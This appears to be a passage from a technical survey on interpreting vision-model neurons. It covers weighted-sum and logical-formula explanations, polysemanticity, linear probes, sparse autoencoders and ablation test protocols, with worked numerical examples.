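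To test the explanations, Oikarinen and Weng used a different SigLIP model to predict activations on new images, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. They tested the second-to-last layer of each network, which for the vision transformers meant feed-forward neurons in the last block.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
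| ViT-B/16 | 0.172 | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.055 | 0.188 | 0.218 |

The weighted sums predict activations much better than single labels do, but a correlation of 0.349 leaves about 88% of the variance unexplained. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced ResNet-50's activations with the predicted ones, the best weighted sums scored 0.07, on a scale where 0 means always predicting the neuron's mean and 1 means predicting perfectly. They suspect that much of the gap is due to neurons that have no simple explanation, though better explanations and better predictions would also help.

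### Describing a neuron as a logical formula

An earlier method, from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), describes a neuron with a logical formula instead of a sum. It extends Network Dissection to concepts combined with AND, OR and NOT. The method uses beam search, which starts with single concepts. At each step, it adds one concept to each of the ten best formulas and keeps the ten new formulas whose areas in the images overlap most with the neuron's active areas. Beam search can miss the best formula, but *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that always finds it.

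Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. As the maximum formula length grew from one concept to ten, the average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099. The search for longer formulas includes the shorter ones, so the average could not fall, but many longer formulas also corrected a misleading label. For example, unit 106 responds to sports fields in general, but Network Dissection labelled it "bullring". The longer formula listed pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields.

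They then inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic. The other 69% responded to a meaningful combination, but the formula didn't always make this obvious. For example, the unit described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. A neuron that seems to combine dogs with brick walls might likewise respond to a texture that both share. Looking at where in the images the neuron is active can help rule this out.

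A formula such as "dog AND snow" can describe a neuron that is active only when a dog and snow appear together, whereas a weighted sum would also predict some activity when only one of them appears. But a formula treats the neuron as either active or inactive. Mu and Andreas counted only the top 0.5% of activations as active, so their formulas would miss a weaker response like neuron 136's response to dogs. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) uses a separate formula for each range of activations. According to Oikarinen and Weng, this produces five ranges and 15 concepts per neuron, which is hard to follow.

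The original method is also limited for vision transformers because, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, it needs images with outlined concepts and mainly suits convolutional neurons. INVERT doesn't need outlines because it builds its formulas from labels for whole images.

### Selectivity in larger models

Dravid and colleagues studied whether neurons become more selective as models grow. They focused on "Rosetta neurons", which their correlation method matches across two models. Each pair of models consisted of an image generator and a second vision model, such as OpenCLIP or DINOv2. Two neurons matched if each was the other's closest counterpart on 50,000 generated images.

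The number of Rosetta neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has about three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so they make up a smaller share of the total. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend.

For each sampled neuron, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, the 20 images with the highest average activation and their activation maps. They asked it whether a single visual feature explained all 20 images. As OpenCLIP models grew, the share of Rosetta neurons with a single feature rose, while the share among other neurons fell. DINOv2 and the image generators showed the same pattern.

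Their explanation is that a model has more features to represent than neurons to hold them. In their model, a feature's importance falls with its rank $r$ in proportion to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. The best way to divide limited capacity gives each feature an isolation score of

$$s_r = \max\left(0,\; \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1\right),$$

which measures how far one feature dominates the neuron that represents it best. The cutoff $r_0$ grows with the number of neurons as $N^{1/\beta}$. Take $\beta = 2$ and $r_0 = 100$. The feature ranked 10th has a score of 99, the 50th has a score of 3, and everything beyond the 100th stays mixed with other features. With four times as many neurons, $r_0$ doubles to 200. The score of the 50th feature rises to 15, and the 150th goes from 0 to 0.78. If this is right, a search for an important concept such as "dog" has a better chance of finding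 a dedicated neuron than a search for a rare one, and a larger model improves the odds for both.

The evidence for greater selectivity depends on how reliable GPT-5.4 is as a judge. In a check on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, GPT-5.4 looked at a neuron's top 20 images and then predicted which of ten new images would activate the neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the five inactive images came from the bottom half of the neuron's activations.

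The judgements also cover only 20 of 50,000 images, so a neuron like 136 could pass as a pure snow neuron. The instructions allowed any shared texture or shape to count as a single feature, so a fur neuron would also count. A high rate of single-feature neurons therefore doesn't imply a high rate of object-specific neurons. DINOv3 is an exception to the growth in Rosetta neurons. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is its training, which constrains the model's intermediate representations.

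A search for dog neurons can still use the matching procedure as an extra check. A candidate neuron with a close counterpart in a second model is more likely to respond to a single feature. Comparing its responses to images of dogs, cats and fur coats then helps to show whether that feature is dogs.

### Vision transformers compared with convolutional networks

A direct comparison of how polysemantic vision transformers and ResNets are would need the same measure on comparable layers, and the existing evidence is less direct. Dreyer and colleagues found that example images were less similar to each other for vision transformer neurons than for ResNet neurons, which suggests that the transformer neurons mix more features. Oikarinen and Weng found that short weighted sums of concepts predict neurons in ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 about equally well, which suggests little difference between the two.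 The sums predict neurons in ViT-L/32 much less well, but this might be because those neurons mix more features or because they respond to features that have no names.

Estimates of how many neurons are polysemantic vary widely even among convolutional networks. Mu and Andreas counted 31% of the units they inspected as polysemantic. *PURE* (2024) found that splitting the example images into two groups made a clear difference for a few hundred of 2,048 neurons. O'Mahony and colleagues saw some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed in one late layer. These studies used different networks and definitions, so their percentages would not be comparable with one from a vision transformer.

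### Are shared neurons a fault of the method?

One view is that shared neurons mostly result from how researchers search for them. A fur neuron appears in a list of dog neurons because the comparison set had no cats, and the vertical-rails unit looked incoherent because the dataset lacked a word for rails. The ranking score can also make neurons look shared. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) selected the 30% of units in the language model GPT-2 with the highest activations for positive film reviews, then did the same for negative ones. The two lists overlapped by more than 60%. The researchers interpret this as polysemanticity, but units that are strongly active on all text would be on both lists anyway.

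A deeper objection is that single neurons are the wrong thing to examine. O'Mahony and colleagues argue that a concept may correspond to a direction that combines many neurons. An individual neuron would then seem to respond to several concepts because it contributes to several directions.

The opposing view is that shared neurons show how the model represents concepts. Fur is evidence for dogs, cats and bears, so a single fur neuron can serve all three. If a model has more features than neurons, as Dravid and colleagues assume, some neurons must also combine unrelated features. Training also affects how much concepts share features. Dreyer and colleagues applied the same method to two networks and found that a ResNet-50 with more extensive training had a concept specific to Komondors, while the corresponding concept in the other network also covered mops.

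Interventions also support this view. When Haider and colleagues zeroed the 30% of GPT-2 units most active for one emotion, accuracy fell by 59 to 88 percentage points on that emotion and by 1 to 30 points on the others. Removing so many units could do general damage, but zeroing them only when their activations were in the range typical of the target concept reduced the harm to other concepts by up to 25 points. Some shared units therefore seem to distinguish concepts partly by how active they are, although others had the same range for every concept.

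Better comparison images can correct the mistake of calling a fur neuron a dog neuron, but the model does use one neuron for several animals. Whether that neuron belongs in the results depends on their purpose. Researchers who want to change only how the model handles dogs should leave it out, because changing it would also affect cats. If they are studying how the model recognises dogs, they should include it, since fur may be part of the evidence the model uses.

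## Directions and sparse features in place of single neurons

A vision transformer can distinguish dogs from cats even if no single neuron does. Later layers may separate the two by combining a fur neuron, which responds to both animals, with neurons for snouts and ears. A search that scores neurons one at a time finds the fur neuron but misses the combination. Many researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

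### More features than neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and has to represent cats, cars and dogs.

| Patch shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

If the comparison set is half cats and half cars, neuron 1 activates more on every dog than on any car, but less than on any cat, so its AUC for dogs is 0.5. Neuron 2 also has an AUC of 0.5. The sum of the two has an AUC of 1, so a direction in this layer separates dogs from cats and cars, though no single neuron does.

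The sum fails when several things appear at once. If a patch shows a cat in a car and the activations add up, the sum is 2, which is higher than for a dog. A layer can therefore hold more features than neurons only if few of them are present together. The linear representation hypothesis makes this precise. As Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define it, a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of $d$ activations satisfies

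$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i \mathbf{d}_i, \qquad c \gg d, \qquad |\mathbf{d}_a \cdot \mathbf{d}_b| \le \varepsilon \;\; (a \ne b),$$

where the $\mathbf{d}_i$ are directions of length 1 and only a few of the strengths $z_i$ differ from zero. There are many more directions than dimensions, and any two are nearly at right angles.

A large layer can represent more features than it has neurons because many directions in it are nearly orthogonal. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.036. If eight features are present with a strength of 1 each, they shift the reading of a ninth by about 0.10. If 60 are present, the shift is about 0.28.

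Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, take the hypothesis to imply that neurons are the wrong place to look for concepts. However, the geometry proves only that a layer could store features this way. The case against neurons is also weaker for hidden units than for the token as it leaves a block, because GELU acts on each hidden unit separately, which creates an incentive during training to align concepts with individual units.

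### Concept directions and linear probes

The simplest way to find a concept's direction uses the same positive and comparison sets as a search for neurons. Let $\mathbf{s}_i$ be the vector of all pooled activations in a layer on image $i$. The difference of means is

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in \text{pos}} \mathbf{s}_i - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{comp}} \mathbf{s}_i,$$

and an image's score for the concept is $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{s}_i$. Entry $j$ of $\mathbf{v}$ is neuron $j$'s mean difference $\Delta_j$. Ranking neurons by mean difference therefore amounts to reading off the largest entries of this vector and discarding the rest.

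A linear probe learns its weights instead. It predicts the probability that image $i$ shows the concept as

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{s}_i + b)}},$$

and training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[c_i \log p_i + (1-c_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert^2,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 for positive images and 0 for comparison images. The last term keeps the weights small. A layer of ViT-B/16 has 3,072 hidden units, so with 1,000 images a probe can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels at random. Only its accuracy on images outside the training set is informative.

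Distractors in the image sets affect both methods. Suppose leashes appear in 80% of dog images and 5% of comparison images, and dogs and leashes have perpendicular directions of length 1. The difference of means is then the dog direction plus 0.75 times the leash direction. A photograph of a leash alone scores 0.75, compared with 1 for a dog without a leash. A probe can learn to give leashes no weight if the evidence for dogs is clear, but it will give them some weight whenever that evidence is noisy.

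Probes can recover a lot of information from vision transformers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the final class token of CLIP ViT-B/16 that identified 200 bird species with 79.9% accuracy. They object to TCAV, a well-known method based on concept directions, because it shows correlation and not causation. The same objection applies to a neuron that ranks first in a search.

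### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions without any labels. In the version that Stevens and colleagues use, an encoder turns a token $\mathbf{x}$ of width $d$ into $n$ feature activations, most of them zero, and a decoder reconstructs the token from them:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}},$$

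and training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(\mathbf{x}).$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$. TopK versions keep only the $k$ highest activations and set the rest to zero.

The layer with two neurons shows what the sparsity penalty does. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (0.71, 0.71) for dogs. A dog patch with activations of (0.7, 0.7) can be reconstructed as 0.99 of the dog direction or as 0.7 each of the cat and car directions. The penalty favours the dog feature because its total activity is 0.99, against 1.4 for the pair. But sparsity is an assumption about how features combine, and it gives the wrong answer for a patch that shows a cat in a car. That patch has activations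 of (1, 1), and the penalty again favours the dog feature, with a total activity of 1.41 against 2.

Features can be ranked over image sets using the same pooling rules and scores as neurons. Most features are exactly zero on most images, so ties are common. A feature that is active on 30% of dog images and on no other images has an AUC of only 0.65. Distractors are still a problem, since a leash feature can rank above a dog feature.

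In the method of Stevens and colleagues, a user marks some patches in an image, and the program adds up each feature's activations there, keeps the features with the highest totals, and retrieves other images that activate them. This is quick, but without a comparison set it has the same weakness as the positive mean. Fel and colleagues found three features in DINOv2 that encode position and are active on a large share of tokens. Ranking features by the number of images in which they are active would put these three near the top for any concept.

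### Features found in vision transformers

Stevens and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 features, 32 times the token width, on 100 million patch tokens from layer 11 of CLIP and of DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. The two features would have seemed equivalent if tested only on pictures of Brazil.

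Stevens and colleagues also tested features by editing them. Reducing a "blue feathers" feature changed a classifier's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a "sand" feature on every patch changed the labels of the sandy patches and left the other labels almost unchanged. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such edits succeed. The researchers also chose the sparsity penalty and learning rate by looking at the resulting features, and they acknowledge that finding features suitable for editing still takes manual exploration.

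Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained TopK autoencoders on each layer's output tokens in three models: a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. They then annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. Early features detected colours, lines and other patterns within a patch. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only those that fitted inside a single patch. Features in the middle layers were harder to name, and some responded to vanishing points or to the gap between two objects. Later features responded to objects and their parts, such as the foreheads of various animals.

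*Inside the Visual Mind* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, introduces ViSAE, a toolbox that focuses on naming features. It has a probing set of 64,000 images and a vocabulary of 16,000 concepts at four levels, from colours and edges through textures and objects to actions and relations. The autoencoder learns from these images, and CLIP then matches each feature to a concept. Some features come from the class token, such as "cat" in layer 11, and others come from patches, such as "dotted fur" in layer 6.

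*Inside the Visual Mind* reports that its probing set covers concepts 20 times as efficiently as ImageNet, and that its vocabulary improves interpretation accuracy by 28.7% over existing concept sets. Editing the features raised accuracy by 48.2% for waterbirds on land, the worst-performing group in the Waterbirds dataset. The first two figures compare sets of images and lists of words, so they don't establish whether features represent concepts better than neurons do.

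NeuronEye, by Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), uses features to improve a model's answers. The "neurons" in its name are actually features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder reads image tokens inside the language models Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA rather than inside a plain vision transformer. NeuronEye discards features that are active on too few images, pools the others over patches, and labels each from the images and patches where it is most active. It then groups the features into 64 clusters and strengthens the clusters relevant to a question.

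On CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, NeuronEye raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 78.5 to 81.6. LLaVA-1.6-7B gained 12.1 points on spatial relations but lost 8.3 on counting. The gains are only indirect evidence that the features are meaningful, because NeuronEye also adds trained components that select clusters and feed them back into the model.

### Features compared with raw neurons

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison of features and raw neurons. They mixed the two at random, 640 per layer, and rated each as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0) without knowing which kind it was. Sixteen participants from outside the field also gave ratings. Both groups rated features higher than neurons in every layer.

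They then measured how much of a model's prediction a small set of units can account for. Let $m$ be the score for the correct class minus the average score over all classes. If $m(C)$ is its value with only the selected units, $m(\varnothing)$ its value with none and $m(G)$ its value with all of them, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The results are averages over sets of different sizes, for 1,500 ImageNet images:

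| Units kept | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The gap is large, but two details limit what it implies about searching hidden units. The autoencoders were applied to the token as it leaves a layer, so the raw neurons are most likely the token's 768 entries. Ghiasi and colleagues found units in vectors of that width harder to interpret than units in the wider hidden layer. Sparse features also have a built-in advantage on this measure, because a small set can include most of the features active on an image, while nearly all raw entries are active on every image.

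Neither test compares the best feature for a concept with the best neuron for the same concept. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations of features rely on indirect measures or on inspecting examples, and they propose matching features to human annotations. A researcher who already has image sets for "dog" can compare neurons with features by ranking both on those images, then scoring the top-ranked neuron and feature on new ones.

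### Unstable, split and missing features

Two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting values can learn substantially different dictionaries. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this with synthetic data whose true directions they knew. Each of a million vectors had 768 entries and combined about 60 directions. After training, the researchers matched learned directions to true ones, measured their cosine similarity, and correlated the learned activations with the true ones. A perfect score on both measures is 1.

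| True directions | ReLU: directions | ReLU: activations | TopK: directions | TopK: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.982 | 0.862 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.227 | 0.048 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.181 | 0.023 |

Both types learned the directions well when there were four times as many directions as dimensions, but badly when there were 16 times as many. The data was built to follow the linear representation hypothesis, so real activations could be harder to learn from. But Stevens and colleagues trained on 100 times as many vectors, which may help.

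The encoder makes mistakes even when the directions are good. For 3,072 directions, Choi and colleagues kept the ReLU dictionary and calculated the best activations for each vector separately, which raised the correlation from 0.833 to 0.975. In a search, the encoder's mistakes could make a dog feature look inactive on some images of dogs. Their own method calculates activations this way throughout training, and it recovered the directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries agreed between runs 17.6% better on average than those of six standard methods. Agreement between runs correlated strongly with correctness in the synthetic tests (0.90 for directions), so training two autoencoders and keeping the features that appear in both is a sensible check.

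A dictionary can also contain dead features, which are never active, and duplicates, which can fill the top ranks. It is harder to notice when a concept is split across several features. Suppose three features each respond to a different third of the dog images and to nothing else. Each has an AUC of 0.67, lower than the 0.84 of a neuron that is active on 70% of dogs and 2% of other images, but their sum identifies every dog with no false positives. Adding up the leading features, or training a small probe on them, can reveal such a split.

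Mencattini and colleagues describe splitting within a single image, where different features cover neighbouring patches of one object, leaving gaps in each feature's map. They attribute part of the problem to the training loss, which treats every patch separately. Shuffling the patches of all images would not change the loss, even though neighbouring patches usually show the same thing. Their alternative describes each patch as a smooth part shared with its neighbours plus a local part. It recovered synthetic concepts better in 288 of 300 settings, and its features in DINOv2 matched concepts more closely, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

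Sparse features don't capture all the information in the tokens. Kim and colleagues accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the tokens' variance unexplained. A rare concept such as rain may account for far less than that, so an autoencoder can omit it with little effect on the loss, and the model may represent rain even if no feature does.

A feature's activation map can also be misleading. For many ImageNet classes, Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" features that are active across the image except on the object, and that become inactive when the object is removed. Suppose a dog covers 20 of an image's 196 patches, and an Elsewhere feature for dogs has an activation of 1 on the other 176. Its mean activation over all patches is 0.90, compared with 0.10 for a feature that has an activation of 1 on only the dog. The Elsewhere feature would rank high for "dog" but fail a check of whether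 it is active on the dog, even though its activity depends on the dog being present. Fel and colleagues interpret these features as a kind of negation, but they acknowledge that the surrounding patches may simply contain evidence about the object.

### Concepts as regions

Fel and colleagues also question whether concepts are directions. They trained an autoencoder on DINOv2 with 32,000 features, eight of them active per token, and kept its directions close to real activations to make the dictionary more stable. The autoencoder explained more than 88% of the variance, but its directions were more similar to one another than the linear representation hypothesis predicts and were concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

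Their alternative, the Minkowski representation hypothesis, describes a token by its closeness to landmarks. The landmarks $\mathbf{a}_j$ form groups $T_i$, such as animals, colours and textures, and a token is

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i \in S}\;\sum_{j \in T_i} z_j \mathbf{a}_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1,$$

where $S$ contains the few groups that apply. A patch of a brown rabbit would be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. Within a group, the weights add up to 1, so the token lies between the landmarks and can't move past them. Under the linear hypothesis, a strength $z_i$ has no upper limit.

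The idea fits how attention works. Each head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and the layer sums the outputs of its heads. The derivation does not cover the feed-forward layer.

Fel and colleagues report three observations in support of the hypothesis. Straight lines between tokens leave the area where real tokens lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stay within it. About ten landmarks per image reconstruct the tokens at least as well as the sparse autoencoder does. The weights also show groups of concepts that occur together. These observations are not decisive, because many kinds of curved data would give the first result, and reconstructing a single image from its own landmarks is easier than reconstructing all images from one dictionary. Fel and colleagues call the hypothesis preliminary, and they studied only one architecture.

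The two hypotheses may often give similar results in a search on ordinary images, because a landmark is a corner of its region and so scores higher than the rest of the region along some direction. The difference matters more for steering, because pushing a token beyond the landmark would produce activations that no image causes. It also matters for anyone who wants a definitive list of concepts, because the tokens alone do not determine the landmarks. The same region can be a sum of different sets of parts, as a regular hexagon is the sum of either three line segments or two triangles.

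The hypothesis offers little support for going back to single neurons. In the dictionary from DINOv2, each direction was spread over many entries of the token, but that result doesn't cover hidden units.

### When a single neuron is the better choice

Studying a single neuron requires no extra training, but a sparse autoencoder has to be trained on a large set of activations. For Stevens and colleagues' 100 million tokens, these take up about 307 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Using an existing autoencoder can reduce this work. Joseph and colleagues provide more than 80 trained ones with Prisma, and Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, built one for CLIP that locates concepts patch by patch. *Mind the Tail* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on ImageNet worked about as well for selecting training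 images from two bird datasets as autoencoders trained on those datasets. But a model or layer without a published autoencoder still needs a new one.

A neuron also corresponds to a specific row of $W_1$ and column of $W_2$, so it is the same for everyone who downloads the model. A feature depends on the autoencoder's training run, and the autoencoder reconstructs the activations with some error. Ablating a neuron changes one number that the model itself computes, whereas an edit to a feature reaches the model only through the autoencoder's decoder.

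A linear probe can help decide whether a single neuron is enough to represent a concept. If the best neuron has an AUC of 0.93 on new images and a probe on the whole layer reaches 0.95, the neuron carries most of the layer's information about the concept. If the neuron reaches only 0.75 and the probe still reaches 0.95, the concept is probably spread over many units, and a direction or a group of features will describe it better.

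## Removing or changing the neurons to see whether the model uses them

The neurons that respond best to dogs are not always the ones the model uses to recognise them. Researchers can test which neurons the model uses by removing them (ablation) or changing their activations.

### A strong response without an effect

Let $\mathbf{v}_j$ be column $j$ of $W_2$, through which neuron $j$ affects the rest of the network. In the last block, the effect on the prediction is easy to calculate if the final normalisation is ignored. Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the classifier's weights for "dog" minus its weights for the runner-up class. The neuron's activation on the class token then adds

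$$h_j\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)$$

to the lead of "dog" over the runner-up. Take two neurons that are active on every dog image and on nothing else:

| Neuron | Activation on dogs | $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$ | Added to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Q | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |

Neurons P and Q both have an AUC and an average precision of 1. If "dog" leads the runner-up by 0.5, removing P reduces the lead to 0.47, while removing Q changes the model's prediction to the runner-up. P has little effect because its column is very short or points in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output.

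*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) reports a correlation of only 0.111 across neurons between average activation and relevance, which is the share of a prediction that a backward calculation assigns to each neuron.

### Ways to change an activation

The usual interventions replace $h_j$, on every token of the image, with one of four values:

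| Method | New activation |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a set of images |
| Resample ablation | Its activation on another image |
| Amplification | $s\,h_j$ with $s > 1$, for example double |

Removing or changing a neuron can give the later layers an input unlike any they normally receive, and the output may change for that reason alone. Zero is a normal value for a neuron whose activation is close to 0 on most images, as is true of many neurons after GELU. But if a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, zero is far outside its normal range, and removing its constant contribution can do damage unrelated to the concept being studied.

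Replacing the activation with its mean works better for that second neuron, but not for a neuron that has an activation of 5 on 10% of images and 0 on the rest, because its mean is 0.5, a value it never takes. The choice of images also matters, since a mean over dog images alone would leave most of the dog signal in place.

Resampling always uses a value that the neuron can produce, but that value may form an unnatural combination with the other neurons' activations. For example, if the value comes from a picture of a car, the dog neuron is inactive while the neurons for fur and snouts remain active. Amplifying an activation that is already high can push it beyond its normal range. Amplification also shows only that a neuron can influence the output, not that it does so at its usual strength.

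Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these methods and added peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common activation. They distinguish two causes of damage: the loss of the information the neuron provided, and the noise from moving the network away from its usual state. In a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches, one of the models they tested, they ablated random entries of the attention layers' weighted values before the output projection and measured accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

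| Method | None ablated | 50% ablated | 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 80.32% | 47.72% | 0.20% |
| Mean | 80.32% | 48.65% | 0.17% |
| Zero | 80.32% | 48.65% | 0.50% |
| Resample | 80.32% | 39.29% | 0.37% |

The three constant values gave almost the same result, with smaller differences between them than between random selections of units. Resampling did more damage at 50%, but the replacement activations came from images of random pixels, which are much further from normal input than another photograph would be. The agreement between zero and mean may not hold for feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues chose attention units partly because most of them have activations centred on zero, whereas GELU biases activations towards positive values.

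It makes sense to run both zero and mean ablation on a feed-forward neuron. If only one of them makes the model worse at recognizing dogs, the replacement value may be responsible.

### A test protocol

A drop in accuracy on dogs is hard to interpret by itself, because removing enough neurons harms everything. A more informative test has four steps:

1. Select the top $k$ neurons on one set of images and keep another set for the test.
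2. Ablate the $k$ neurons together, for several values of $k$, such as 1, 5, 20 and 100.
3. Measure the loss on dogs, on related concepts such as cats and wolves, and on everything else.
4. Repeat the test many times with $k$ random neurons from the same layer that have similar activations on the dog images.

Most neurons are nearly inactive on any one image, so zeroing a random set changes little, and almost any set of active neurons would appear important in comparison. Choosing random neurons with activations similar to those of the tested neurons removes this advantage. Matching by $|h_j|\,\lVert\mathbf{v}_j\rVert$, the length of the vector that the neuron adds to a token, is stricter because it also accounts for the output weights.

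*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies similar controls to whole blocks of a network that is partly a transformer. The controls change the tokens by the same amount and in the same positions as the ablation, but the changes are unrelated to what the block computed. A control for one neuron would replace its contribution with a random vector of equal length.

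Suppose that ablating 20 candidates and 20 matched random neurons lowers accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Neurons removed | Dogs | Cats and wolves | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Matched random neurons, average | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | 18 | 3 | 0 |

The candidates matter mainly for dogs. If the difference for cats and wolves were also 18 points, the candidates would be better described as neurons for furry animals. If removing each of 99 random sets lowered accuracy on dogs by less than 20 points, the chance that the candidates ranked first among the 100 sets by luck would be 1%.

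The measure of accuracy should fit the concept. ImageNet labels dogs by breed, so a model that starts classifying every husky as a malamute loses accuracy on huskies but still recognises dogs. Adding up the probabilities of all the dog classes shows whether the model fails to recognise dogs or only confuses breeds. It also detects drops in confidence too small to change the model's top prediction.

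*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) ablated a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mainly on feline classes, so the effect depended on the shared feature rather than on a single class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) zeroed neurons specific to certain emotions in an audio model, using random neurons as a control. Zeroing the emotion-specific neurons lowered accuracy on angry and happy speech but changed it little for the other emotions.

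### Redundancy and self-repair

A small effect does not prove that the model ignores a neuron, because other neurons may carry the same information. Suppose a model answers "dog" whenever the total evidence exceeds 1, and two neurons each contribute 1.5. Removing either one leaves 1.5, so the model still answers "dog", but removing both leaves 0 and the answer changes. Testing neurons one at a time would miss this effect, so the protocol ablates groups of increasing size.

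Even zeroing a group of neurons may not remove a concept. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that zeroing all 14 neurons identified for "dog" in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, did not stop the model from drawing dogs. Zeroing 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" did remove the style of his famous paintings. The paper's explanation for the dog result is that the information is spread across the network, so the 14 neurons held only part of it.

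Later layers can also offset an ablation, an effect known as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines neurons in the last feed-forward layer after an attention head is removed. Most of the neurons that compensated best normally work against the model's output, and they did so less after the ablation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether this should count as repair, since the opposition between the components already exists in the intact model. For example, suppose a head adds 3 to the correct answer's score and a second component responds by subtracting 1. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. On either interpretation, the measured drop understates what the head contributed.

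These two studies concern language models, but *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* also finds compensation in a vision model. The amount of compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the change.

### Second-order effects in CLIP

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) looked for a way to measure a neuron's effect without redundancy hiding it. They distinguish three effects of a neuron on CLIP's image embedding. The direct effect is what the neuron adds to the class token that reaches the output without passing through later layers. The indirect effect is the total change in the output when the neuron is ablated, including the changes this causes in all later layers. The second-order effect is the part that passes from the neuron through later attention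 heads and then directly to the output.

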